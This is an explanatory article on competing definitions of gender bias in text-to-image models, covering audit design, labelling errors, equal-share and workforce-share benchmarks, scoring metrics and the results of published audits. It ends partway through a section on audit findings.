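# Competing definitions of gender bias in AI image generation

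## What a gender audit of an image generator measures

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written prompt. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E and GPT Image models, and Google's Gemini image models. Since about 2022, researchers have audited such models for gender bias, most often by requesting pictures of people at work and counting how many of the people look like women. They broadly agree on this method but have no common standard for interpreting the result. Some count any departure from equal numbers of men and women as bias, while others count a departure from real-world data such as labour statistics. Still others compare the images with the model's training data or examine how they depict men and women.

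Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 100 images of a teacher with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, using prompts that did not mention gender. A classifier labelled 55 of the figures as women and 45 as men. An auditor who expects an even split would find no clear evidence of bias, because the margin of error with 100 images is about 9.8 percentage points either way. However, women make up 74% of teachers in the US labour statistics that Gupta and Brown used. An auditor who expects the images to match the workforce would therefore find women under-represented by 19 points, about twice the margin of error.

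### Why an audit needs many images

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) describes a three-stage design that current models share. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. A second network uses those numbers to guide how the image is generated, typically by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Because the starting noise differs, the same prompt yields a different image on each run. A realistic picture of a person usually suggests a gender, even when the prompt, such as "a photo of a teacher", doesn't specify one.

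A single picture is almost useless as evidence of bias, because a picture of a male teacher could come from a model that draws men 5% of the time or 95% of the time. Auditors instead look at how often each gender appears over many runs. They summarise this as the female share, p, which is the proportion of images for a prompt in which the annotator or classifier marks the figure as female. The precision of p depends on the number of images, n. Near an even split, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or about 22 percentage points for 20 images, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400.

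### The steps of an audit

An auditor begins by writing gender-neutral prompts, which ask for a person without stating a gender. Gupta and Brown combined 20 occupations with five templates, including "a photo of a {occupation}" and "a headshot of a {occupation}". *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used one template with 100 words, 40 of them professions and the rest personality traits, activities, objects and places.

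Small changes of wording can reverse the result. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave GPT Image 1.5 four prompts that most speakers would treat as interchangeable, and generated 400 images for each. Women made up 0.8% of the figures for "a human being", 8.0% for "an individual", 36.2% for "a person" and 72.5% for "someone". *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found a smaller effect in Midjourney, where 82.1% of images showed a man when the prompt named an occupation and 65.7% did when it described the role instead. Neutral prompts are harder to write in some languages. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, tested prompts in German, where *Buchhalter*, the ordinary word for an accountant, is grammatically masculine. When prompts named the occupation directly, Playground v2.5 produced about 70% male faces in English and over 80% in German.

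The auditor then generates the images, usually with default settings, to learn what the model produces without further guidance. The number of images per prompt varies widely between audits. Gupta and Brown generated 20 per prompt with each of four Stable Diffusion models, 8,000 in all. Klassert and colleagues generated four per prompt, which is enough to calculate averages over their 151 occupations but far too few to support a finding about any one of them.

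The next step is to label each image by gender. Most auditors use software for this because human annotators are slow and expensive. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis library, and one of them checked 50 images by hand, agreeing with the software on 48. Lyu and colleagues examined this step more thoroughly by having two annotators label 6,000 images from three models, then running seven automated tools on the same images. On average, humans could not assign a gender to 12.48% of the images, because they showed no person, several people or no visible face. Software may assign one anyway. Attempts to screen out such images can also go wrong. One tool, CLIP-Prob, discarded 80.9% of the clear images along with the unclear ones. It overstated the bias of Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the least biased of the three models, by 26.95%, which moved that model into second place.

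Classifiers also tend to mislabel one gender more often than the other. In the same tests, FairFace correctly identified 98.7% of male figures but only 88.3% of female ones. At those rates, an evenly split set of images would be labelled about 45% female, five points too low. That error is as large as the teacher images' distance from an even split, although DeepFace, which labelled those images, may err differently.

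To compute p, the auditor must then decide whether the denominator includes images that nobody could label. Lyu and colleagues found that 24.18% of all images across the three models showed a woman. Excluding the unlabeled images raises the female share to about 28%.

The auditor first needs a view of what bias is at the next step, when comparing p with another value. One candidate is one half. Another is the reference share, r, which is the proportion of women in a chosen real population, such as employed teachers in the United States. A third is the share of women in the model's training images. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines bias as the observed proportion minus the proportion in an "ideal" reference distribution that depends on context, so someone must choose that distribution before the bias can be computed.

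An auditor who uses r rather than one half as the benchmark must still decide which occupations and which country r should describe. Gupta and Brown compared images of a "cleaner" with a figure of 46% women, which combines about 29% for janitors with about 89% for maids and housekeepers. Klassert and colleagues used German employment statistics and found no increase in bias relative to them, whereas an earlier study had found image models more biased than US labour data. The two studies tested different models, and the German job sectors only roughly matched the prompts, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the reference population alone.

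The last step is to combine the results for many prompts into one score for the model, and the method of averaging can change how models rank. Gupta and Brown scored their four models in two ways.

| Model | Male share of all images | Mean distance from an even split (points) | Mean gap from US workforce share of women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | −27.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | −27.6 |
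| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 32.5 | −31.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | −20.4 |

The oldest model does marginally better than the newest on distance from an even split, but the newest is ahead by almost seven points on the workforce gap. This reversal seems to come mainly from how the gaps are averaged rather than from the choice of reference. The workforce shares of the 20 occupations average just over 50% women, so the two references nearly coincide across the whole list. But one score discards the direction of each gap before averaging, while the other keeps it and so lets an occupation with too many women cancel one with too few. Pooling results from different models can hide even larger differences. Balestri found that women made up 61.5% of images from two models taken together, a mild skew, but the share was 93.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 29.4% for GPT Image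 1.5.

### What perceived gender can and cannot tell

The labels in these audits record perceived gender, the gender that an annotator or classifier assigns to a figure from its appearance. A label may conflict with how a real person in a photograph identifies, but a generated figure has no gender identity. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that perceived gender is the only kind of gender generated figures have, and that these labels can support valid measurements of disparities between men and women across a whole set of images.

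They support the practice but object that sorting faces by gender reinforces the idea that appearance determines gender, even when there is nobody to misgender. Following the writer Julia Serano, they also distinguish discrimination against women and femininity from discrimination against people who depart from gender norms. A count of perceived men and women can show that a model seldom draws women as engineers, but not how it treats transgender or nonbinary people.

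Most studies allow only two gender labels. Lyu and colleagues gave their annotators a category for figures outside those two, including nonbinary ones, but scored only men and women because the tools they were testing recognise no other values. With two labels, a model can produce an even split while every figure looks conventionally masculine or feminine.

A gender label also depends on who or what assigns it. People read gender from clothing, hair and makeup as well as from the face, and their readings differ between cultures. A face classifier captures only part of this. DeepFace was also trained mainly on real photographs, which generated images may not closely resemble. The female share is therefore best understood as an estimate of how a particular labeller would sort the figures.

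### Operational definitions, and the difference between a skew and a judgement

Gender bias cannot be observed directly. An operational definition specifies which observations will stand for it and how to turn them into a number. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use the example of socioeconomic status, which a researcher may measure by income alone or by combining income with wealth, education and occupation. Each choice brings assumptions with it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of generative AI, distinguishes between a broad background concept, a systematized concept that fixes one meaning, the instruments used to measure it, and the resulting measurements. In the teacher example, the background concept is gender bias. One way to systematize it is as the under-representation of women relative to the US workforce. The instruments are then the five prompts,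 the classifier and the labour statistics, and the measurement is a gap of −19 points.

Auditors who agree on what gender bias means may still disagree about how to measure it, for instance about whether FairFace labels images more accurately than CLIP. Evidence can settle that question, and Lyu and colleagues provide some. Disagreement about what gender bias means is harder to resolve. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people hold several conflicting understandings of it, and argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are really about values. The choice between comparing the teacher images with 50% or with 74% appears to be one of these disputes. More images and a better classifier would give a more exact figure for p, but they would not show which comparison is right.

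Describing a skew is different from judging it unfair. People with opposed views of fairness can agree that 55% of the figures look like women and that this is 19 points below the workforce share. An auditor makes a judgement about fairness when they treat a gap of zero as the way the model ought to behave. How large a gap to tolerate is a further decision.

Published work often blurs this distinction. Smith and colleagues propose using "bias" for measured disparities and "fairness" for the normative goal, but they found studies presented as analyses of bias that measure against an external norm. Lyu and colleagues note that much of the literature uses "bias" and "unfairness" interchangeably. They treat an even split as the fair condition because earlier studies did. Following precedent makes results easier to compare, but it does not justify the even split. Smith and colleagues found that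 authors across the field largely do not defend such ideals.

### The lack of a standard

*Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found no unified framework for measuring bias. Some of the papers did not clearly define the bias they set out to measure. Gender was a subject of 32 papers, 23 of which examined occupations. Only 6 of the 36 went beyond two genders.

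Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, tabulated about 20 studies and likewise concluded that bias evaluation lacks standard approaches. Some teams used human annotators, while others used face classifiers or models that answer questions about an image. Some reported plain percentages, some used a general statistic such as mean absolute deviation, and several devised their own scores.

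Wu and colleagues record conflicting findings about DALL-E 2. One team found only slight gender bias in it, while another placed it among the more severely biased models tested. The first team had a language model write prompts about people and objects, and labelled the faces with classifiers. The second used fixed templates with adjectives and professions, and labelled the images with CLIP. The teams also used different bias scores. With so many differences, a reader cannot tell which produced the disagreement.

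Smith and colleagues, who reviewed papers from 2022 to 2025, write that the literature "lacks a singular definition of fairness". They sort existing definitions into three types: equal representation of groups, agreement with real-world statistics, and equal image quality or accuracy for every group.

Because audits concentrate on occupations, the second of these probably looks more widely applicable than it is. Governments publish the share of women among nurses and judges, so an auditor of occupational images can look up a value for r. Many other prompts have no such figure. Lyu and colleagues included "a photo of one real person who is ambitious", and no labour survey measures the share of women among ambitious people. For a prompt like that, the easiest comparison is with an even split.

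## The view that bias is a departure from equal shares

Under the equal-share definition, a model is biased on a prompt to the extent that its female share, p, differs from one half. Researchers also call this standard demographic parity, statistical parity or uniform equality. In their survey, Wu and colleagues define "context-to-gender" bias as a model's failure to produce women and men with equal probability from gender-neutral prompts.

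### The case for an even split

On this view, a model that nearly always draws a man for "a photo of a doctor" has added something the user did not ask for, because the prompt does not mention gender and both women and men are doctors. *DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022), an early audit, tested professions on the premise that none of them should be tied to a particular gender. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any characteristic with k possible values, each of which should have a share of 1/k, whatever the demographic facts or the training data. With two perceived genders, each should have a half share. When the prompt specifies a gender, as in "female firefighter", the same paper expects 100% women.

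An even split also needs no outside data, so an auditor can apply it equally to images of an engineer, an ambitious person or somebody mowing a lawn. Friedrich and colleagues argue that real distributions differ between countries and groups of users, so a general-purpose model with users all over the world has no universal reference distribution, and equality is a reasonable substitute. They do not claim that it is the only correct choice, and they advise users of their benchmark to consider the distribution that suits their own application.

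Supporters can add that an even split does not treat past exclusion as the norm. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, cite a NASA count in which 61 of the agency's 360 astronauts since its founding were women. A model that drew 17% of astronauts as women would match that record, but the record shows whom NASA selected and is a poor guide to who could do the job. Hammad and Sowah worry that images that repeat such patterns narrow people's ideas of who can succeed in a field.

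### Scoring the same skew in different ways

Suppose a model draws a woman in 90 of 100 images, so p, the share of women, is 0.9. The parity gap is the absolute difference between p and 0.5, so here it is 0.4, or 40 percentage points. The gap ranges from 0 points for an even split to 50 when every figure has the same gender.

Cho and colleagues used the mean absolute deviation from a uniform distribution, which is the distance between each gender's share and 0.5, averaged over the genders. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this is (|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) / 2 = 0.4. With two genders, the result always equals the parity gap. The formula is more useful with more categories, such as the ten skin tones in the same audit, where the uniform share is 0.1. Some auditors add the distances instead of averaging them, which gives 0.8 for the same images, so scores from different papers are not always on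 the same scale.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the gender of the next figure is. If p is the share of one gender, entropy is H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which gives 1 bit for an even split and 0.469 bits for p = 0.9. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, one of the measures in *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024), compares two distributions. The divergence of the images from an even split is 1 − H, or 0.531 bits for p = 0.9. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.737 bits instead, or infinity if the model never draws one of the genders. An auditor therefore has to state which version they used.

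A binomial test calculates the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. This probability is called the p-value, and it is a different quantity from the female share p.

| Measure | Even split | p = 0.9 | All figures one gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute deviation, two genders | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.469 | 0 |
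| KL divergence from an even split (bits) | 0 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Binomial p-value, 10 images | 1 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| Binomial p-value, 100 images | 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ |

These measures can rank models differently even though they all use an even split as the benchmark. If one model draws 70% women for each of two prompts, and another draws 50% for one prompt and 90% for the other, both have a mean parity gap of 20 points. Their mean KL divergences differ, at 0.119 and 0.266 bits, because KL divergence rises faster as the skew becomes extreme.

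### Evidence of a skew is not the size of a skew

The last two rows of the table describe the same 90% share, but their p-values differ by many orders of magnitude because a p-value depends on the number of images as well as on how uneven the split is. If 5,200 of 10,000 figures are women, the parity gap is only 2 points but the p-value is below 0.0001. If 4 of 5 figures are women, the gap is 30 points and the p-value is 0.375. The test shows how confident an auditor can be that some skew exists, not whether the skew is large enough to matter, and a non-significant result does not establish balance. Gupta and Brown found that 16 of 80 occupation-model pairs were within the margin of error of an even split, and they treated those results as indicative only.

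Hammad and Sowah's audit shows how easily the two questions become confused. They tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Meta's Emu, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade on 30 prompts, nearly all of them professions. They report making 50 images for each prompt and model, 6,000 in total, and they labelled gender by hand. They then ran a binomial test against 50% for each pair of prompt and model, and counted a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of bias. By that rule, 110 of the 119 pairs in their table show bias. (Stable Cascade has no result for "an architect" because it drew buildings.)

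From this table they conclude that no model does better than another at producing a 1:1 ratio. The p-values cannot support that conclusion. For a CEO, Stable Cascade and Stable Diffusion XL drew only men, Emu drew 98% men and DALL-E 3 drew 78% women. The parity gaps are 50, 50, 48 and 28 points, but all four p-values round to zero. Hammad and Sowah also calculated the probability of an exact 1:1 split, found it below 0.10 for every pair, and took this as a sign that current models are very unlikely to achieve balance. But a model that drew men and women with equal probability would do little better, since a fair coin gives exactly 50 heads in 100 flips about 8% of the time and exactly 25 in 50 about 11%.

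The sample size is also unclear. The published p-values fit tests on 100 images rather than 50, and some of the percentages, such as 73% women among DALL-E 3's pilots, are impossible with 50 images. If 50 is the true number, at least five of the significant results would no longer be significant, though the extreme skews would be. A 62% share, for instance, has a p-value of 0.021 with 100 images and 0.12 with 50.

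DALL-E 3 leaned female for 28 of the 30 prompts. Women made up 82% of its surgeons, while men made up 82% to 100% of the surgeons drawn by the other three models. This may be partly because OpenAI's interface rewrote every prompt before generating the image. In one case, "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. When Hammad and Sowah added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the interface still rewrote it, describing a Middle Eastern man. Because the image model did not receive the neutral prompts the auditors sent, the female share describes OpenAI's whole product and not the image model alone.

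### Audits that make an even split the target

Smith and colleagues apply their distinction between bias and fairness by separating studies that declare a target from those that only report a disparity. They place DALL-Eval in the first group because its formula measures distance from what Cho and colleagues call an "unbiased uniform distribution".

DALL-Eval is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested date from 2022 or earlier, but later audits adopted its measure. Cho and colleagues used prompts of the form "a person who works as a nurse" for 83 professions, along with versions that specified a man or a woman. They generated nine images per prompt and used BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, to classify each figure's apparent gender as male or female. The mean absolute deviation from equal shares was 0.198 for minDALL-E, 0.355 for Karlo and 0.362 for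 Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The baseline for those scores should be above zero. Nine images cannot divide evenly between two genders, so no prompt could score 0 if BLIP-2 labelled all nine. If a fair coin decided the gender in each image, the average score would be about 0.137. Karlo and Stable Diffusion score far above that, but much of minDALL-E's score could be due to chance.

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, explicitly assume that equal proportions of female- and male-appearing images are desirable. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 150 occupations and treated a female share within 4 percentage points of 50% as fair. The typical occupation fell well outside that range, and 64 occupations leaned female while 86 leaned male. Their remedy steers each image towards one gender, which the software picks at random with equal probability. Users can change the probability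 if they prefer other proportions.

They present the even split as a consequence of a formal definition of statistical parity, P(x, y = 1 | a = 1) = P(x, y = 1 | a = 0). Here x is an image, y = 1 means that it has a given label, such as "firefighter", and a is the gender of the figure. The definition requires the label to be equally common among images of women and images of men, which does not by itself produce a 50/50 split. For example, if a collection has 300 images of women and 700 of men, and 30 of the women and 70 of the men are firefighters, the label applies to 10% of each group. The definition holds, but women are only 30% of the firefighters. The even split follows only under the further assumption that the collection as a whole has equal numbers of women and men. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, repeats the formula and reports that most fairness work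 on these models adheres to definitions of this kind.

Felix Friedrich also led the 2024 multilingual study, which applied the same target on a much larger scale. The team wrote 3,630 prompts in nine languages, covering 150 occupations and 20 adjectives. For each prompt, they collected 100 images with a visible face from each of five models, more than 1.8 million images in total, and used FairFace to label gender. Every model scored well above the random baseline in every language. Describing a job instead of naming it usually lowered the score but did not bring it close to zero. Scores also varied by language, with no clear link to grammar. MultiFusion, for example, was considerably more skewed in Spanish than in French, although both languages have gendered nouns.

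If anything, the random baseline in this study is too high, which makes the models look less biased by comparison. The simulated baseline has a standard deviation of 0.1, which implies an average score of about 0.08. For 100 fair coin flips, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the average score is about 0.04.

A small parity gap is good news only if the images also show what the user asked for, so Friedrich and colleagues measured that separately. When they prompted models in languages outside their training, the scores fell towards the random baseline, but the pictures also matched the prompts less well, and the team sometimes needed thousands of attempts to collect 100 faces. The models seem to have produced nearly random people because they could not interpret the prompts.

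### Audits that report a skew without declaring a target

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) covers mainly everyday life rather than occupations. Its 3,217 prompts cover 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations, with wording such as "a person who is baking" or "a person and a pillow". The team generated 200 images per prompt with each of five models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion families. One program located the people in each image and another labelled their gender. The team discarded images with no identifiable man or woman and images with both, leaving 2,293,295 of about 3.2 million. They also dropped a prompt for a given model if fewer than 100 images remained.

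For each prompt they calculated the female share of the remaining images. They called a prompt female-dominated at 70% or more and male-dominated at 30% or less. These are selected averages for groups of similar prompts:

| Type of prompt | Groups with a high female share | Groups with a low female share |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafting 85% | Mowing 3%, gaming 9% |
| Places | School 68%, childcare 60% | Vehicle-related 7%, industrial workplaces 9% |
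| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | Construction 1%, woodworking 1% |

Occupations produced the most extreme results, and most were almost entirely male. Results for objects were much milder, with female shares clustered around 40%. An audit of jobs alone would therefore exaggerate how far these models generally depart from an even split. Among activities, women made up 68% of the figures doing laundry, about 5% of those doing outdoor work on the house, and 24% of those generated from prompts about making money.

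Girrbach and colleagues use cut-offs of 30% and 70% to describe their results, and they do not say that each of these shares should be 50%. But they write that the models "underrepresent" women in financial activities, which implies a standard for comparison. They had no official figures for such activities, so the most natural reading is that the standard is an even split. Even a careful paper can come close to judging a disparity when reporting it.

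The filtering also affects what the shares mean, because the team removed mixed-gender images, including balanced ones such as a man and a woman cooking together. The results describe only images whose identifiable figures all have the same gender. This is a sensible basis for asking which gender a model draws when it draws only one, but it could overstate the imbalance across everything the model produces.

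Balestri used four neutral prompts with no setting, the same ones that gave such different results in GPT Image 1.5. He gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, again generating 400 images for each, and used DeepFace to label the gender of the largest face in every image. GPT Image 1.5 leaned male overall, but Gemini leaned female for all four prompts, with female shares of 86.5% for "a human being", 89.8% for "an individual", 99.0% for "a person" and 99.5% for "someone".

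Balestri's main significance test was for whether gender depended on which model made the image, and it clearly did. The test did not measure whether either model departed from 50%. He suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male skew in the training data and that GPT Image 1.5 may follow its data more closely, but an audit of outputs alone cannot confirm either explanation. The results do rule out a universal tendency to draw men by default.

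### The objection that an even split ignores base rates

Women are 5.8% of airline pilots, according to figures that Hammad and Sowah cite. A model that drew women as half of all pilots would have a parity gap of zero, while showing them more than eight times as often as they occur in the profession. Critics of the equal-share definition regard this as a distortion that the measure cannot reveal. Hammad and Sowah used 50% as the standard in their tests, but in their discussion they asked whether it was the right one and left the question open.

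One reply is that base rates are usually missing. Girrbach and colleagues found official workforce figures for 365 of their 575 occupations and say that no comparable statistics exist for their other prompts, although they could compare household chores with sociological research on who does them. An auditor who insisted on official figures would have to set aside 89% of the 3,217 prompts. For prompts like Balestri's, another reply is that the base rate for "a person" is close to an even split, since women are about half of the world's population. Both Gemini and GPT fail by either standard.

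These replies show that an even split is practical and sometimes uncontroversial. They give weaker support for an even split among pilots or nurses, where workforce figures exist and are far from half. The argument that a global model has no universal reference distribution is also weaker here. Women may be 5% of pilots in one country and 10% in another, but that variation is not a reason to choose 50%. Supporters of an even split for pilots therefore need the ethical claim that a neutral prompt should give women and men equal visibility whatever the workforce looks like.

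Few of them make that claim at any length, and Smith and colleagues found the same across the field. The 2024 multilingual study is a partial exception, with a defence of one paragraph. The target may still be right, but a reader who takes a large parity gap as proof of unfairness has to supply the missing premise.

The even split also depends on the choice of categories, and it looks like a neutral starting point mainly because most audits have only two. Under the 1/k rule, adding a nonbinary label would change the target from one half to one third for each gender. If a model drew only women and men, in equal numbers, its mean absolute deviation would rise from 0 to 0.22. Girrbach and colleagues did offer their classifier a nonbinary option, and it applied the label to 332 of about 5.7 million figures. Few people would argue that a third of all figures should be nonbinary, so an auditor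 who adds the category needs some other reason for the share they expect.

### The objection that opposite skews cancel

A model that drew every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man would produce 50% women over the two prompts. Its overall average would look fair even though its images were completely stereotyped. Real audits contain milder versions of this. Cho and colleagues reported a signed average alongside their main measure, with −1 for all male and +1 for all female. Karlo's average was the closest to zero of the three models, at −0.22, or about 39% women. But its mean absolute deviation was nearly as high as Stable Diffusion's, because it drew every engineer as a man and every library assistant as a woman.

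The objection is sound, but it applies to the order of the arithmetic, not to the equal-share definition. An auditor can keep opposite gaps from cancelling by taking the absolute value of each prompt's gap before averaging, and this makes a large difference in Balestri's data.

| Images | Share of women | Parity gap after pooling all images (points) | Mean of the parity gaps for each prompt and model (points) |
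|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.7% | 43.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 29.4% | 20.6 | 31.9 |
| Both models | 61.5% | 11.5 | 37.8 |

Gemini's two figures agree because its images skew toward the same gender on all four prompts. GPT's differ because its images for the prompt "someone" offset part of the male skew on the other prompts.

Without the sign, the score no longer shows which gender appears more often in a model's images. In their multilingual study, Friedrich and colleagues also calculated the signed average, found it close to zero almost everywhere, and left those results out as misleading. They instead showed direction by calculating the proportion of occupations in which women were the majority. That proportion was mostly below one half, so the models produced male majorities more often than female ones. This measure can only supplement the average gap, because it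 treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority alike.

Opposite skews can also cancel within a single prompt if the auditor pools different wordings of it. Girrbach and colleagues pooled five openings, including "a person", "an individual" and "someone". They checked the effect of each and found only slight shifts that balanced out, so pooling did little harm with their models. With GPT Image 1.5, it would have hidden large skews. The model's images for "an individual" and "someone" have parity gaps of 42 and 22.5 points, but the combined set is about 40% women, a gap of 10 points.

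## The view that bias is a departure from real-world shares

Under the real-world definition, bias is the distance between the female share of a model's images, p, and the reference share, r. Researchers also call this standard proportional representation or proportional equality. A model that draws women as 6% of its airline pilots has a parity gap of 44 points, but it has almost no bias under this definition because women make up close to 6% of US airline pilots.

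### The case for matching a profession's make-up

The main argument for this view is about accuracy. Someone who has never met a crane operator may get an idea of the job from pictures. If women are as common in the pictures as they are in the job, people who look through them won't get a false impression of who does the work.

The definition also distinguishes a model that reflects a skew from one that exaggerates it. Suppose a model draws 10% women for both "pilot" and "judge", which is 40 points below parity in each case. In the US figures that Gupta and Brown used, women are 9% of pilots and 34% of judges, so the model is within a point of the workforce on pilots but 24 points short on judges. The developer can do little about the share of women among real pilots, but the 24-point gap on judges arose in the model or its data.

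The accuracy argument works best for large sets of images, but most users see small ones. If women are 9% of the pilots a model generates, a batch of four pictures will contain only men about 69% of the time. A defender of the argument can reply that people form their ideas from many pictures over many years. Researchers had tested part of this claim about how images affect beliefs by the time text-to-image models came into common use.

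### The origins of the method in image search

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, compared Google's image results with official US employment figures. They began with 96 occupations that had a usable search term, downloaded the top 100 results for each in July 2013, and had three online workers label every image. They then dropped occupations whose images were hard to label, such as firefighters, because many appeared as dark silhouettes, and hairdressers, because the pictures also showed their clients. The remaining 45 occupations had a spread of female shares similar to that of all 535 in the official data.

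Bias in this sense can take two forms. One is exaggeration, where a job that is 75% male in reality is more than 75% male in the images. The other is a shift towards one gender across all jobs.

To detect exaggeration, Kay and colleagues fitted two curves to the 45 pairs of p and r. Both curves predict the log odds of a woman appearing, log(p / (1 − p)). The first uses r itself as the predictor, producing an S-shape that pulls lopsided jobs further towards the extremes. The second uses the log odds of r, and they treated it as the pattern to expect without exaggeration. The S-shaped curve fitted somewhat better, but the evidence was modest, with a p-value of 0.06. The comparison is also imperfect because the second curve exaggerates too if its slope is above 1. With a slope of 1.5 and no overall shift, it predicts about 89% women in the images for a job with 80% women.

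The evidence for a shift towards men was stronger. For an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, the fitted curve predicted that about 45% of the people in the search results would be women, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 48%. In male-majority jobs, exaggeration and the shift both reduced the share of women in the images. In female-majority jobs, the two effects roughly cancelled each other out, so the share of women in the images was close to their share of the workforce.

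Kay and colleagues then tested whether such images change what viewers believe. They asked people in the United States to estimate the percentage of women in various jobs. Two weeks later they showed the same people search results with an altered gender balance and immediately asked again. The first estimates were already good: the real shares accounted for about 72% of the variation in them. The second estimates moved slightly towards the images, according to this equation:

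second estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the images

Someone who first guessed 30% would guess about 31.5% after seeing only men and 38.5% after seeing only women. The paper's introduction describes this as a shift of about 7% on average, but 0.07 is the weight of the images in the second estimate, so viewers' estimates differ by 7 points only between a set with no women and a set with no men. If a set misstates women's share of a profession by 10 points, the equation implies an error of 0.7 points in the viewer's estimate.

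The experiment therefore supports the premise that unrepresentative images can mislead people, but the effect of one viewing was small. Kay and colleagues cite research on television to suggest that repeated exposure might matter more, though they did not test this.

In another experiment, Kay and colleagues showed participants eight search results with varying proportions of men and women. Participants chose one image for an imaginary business presentation and rated the whole set. They tended to favour images and sets that matched the job's majority gender. Kay and colleagues concluded that deliberately exaggerated results might get higher ratings than the existing ones, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether images match the workforce.

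They described three policies for a search engine: exaggerate the stereotype, match the real proportions, or balance the genders. They endorsed none of them, but wrote that matching the real proportions would need only small changes to the existing results, would probably have little effect on perceived quality, and might make people's estimates more accurate over time.

### Gaps, tolerance bands and correlations

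The signed real-world gap is p − r, and a negative value means women appear less often than in the reference population. The sign alone does not show whether the images exaggerate a real imbalance, because a gap of −10 points exaggerates the male majority among judges but understates the female majority among nurses. The absolute gap, |p − r|, discards the direction and, like the parity gap, keeps opposite errors from cancelling in an average.

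A tolerance band turns the gap into a pass or a fail. The model passes on an occupation if |p − r| ≤ t, where t is a threshold the auditor chooses. If r is 34% and t is 5 points, any female share from 29% to 39% passes. A fixed band is lenient when r is near 0% or 100%. Women are 4% of mechanics in the figures Gupta and Brown used, so a model that never draws a female mechanic would pass with a gap of 4 points.

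Some auditors instead report the correlation between p and r across occupations, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together along a straight line. The correlation is 1 whenever the points lie exactly on any rising line, p = a + b × r with b positive. The images match the workforce only if a = 0 and b = 1.

The table shows three invented models and five invented occupations.

| Share of women | Workforce | Model A | Model B | Model C |
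|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation 1 | 20% | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Occupation 2 | 35% | 27.5% | 20% | 30% |
| Occupation 3 | 50% | 50% | 35% | 55% |
| Occupation 4 | 65% | 72.5% | 50% | 60% |
| Occupation 5 | 80% | 95% | 65% | 85% |
| Correlation with workforce | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Slope of the fitted line | | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean signed gap (points) | | 0 | −15 | +1 |
| Mean absolute gap (points) | | 9 | 15 | 5 |
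| Occupations within 5 points | | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Model A exaggerates every imbalance by half, and Model B draws 15 percentage points too few women in every job, yet both have a perfect correlation with the workforce. Model C has the lowest correlation of the three, although it is closest to the workforce by both averages of the absolute gaps and by the tolerance band. The mean signed gap also fails to show Model A's exaggeration, because its errors in male-dominated and female-dominated jobs cancel. The slope does show it, because a value above 1 means that the share of women varies more between jobs in the images than in the workforce.

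### What audits of image generators have found

Two early audits are now mainly of historical interest. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) examined Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 and, according to Gupta and Brown, found that images of occupations matched historical stereotypes more closely than they matched the current workforce. Luccioni and colleagues (2023) examined 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other models and found that men and white people dominated the images.

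Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, found high correlation but poor agreement between generated images and US employment figures for 2022. They tested DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion, taking the first 50 images with people in them for each occupation and having three annotators label each image. The correlations were 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion, but the female share was within 5 percentage points of the official figure in only 8 of 43 occupations for DALL-E 2 and 7 for Stable Diffusion.

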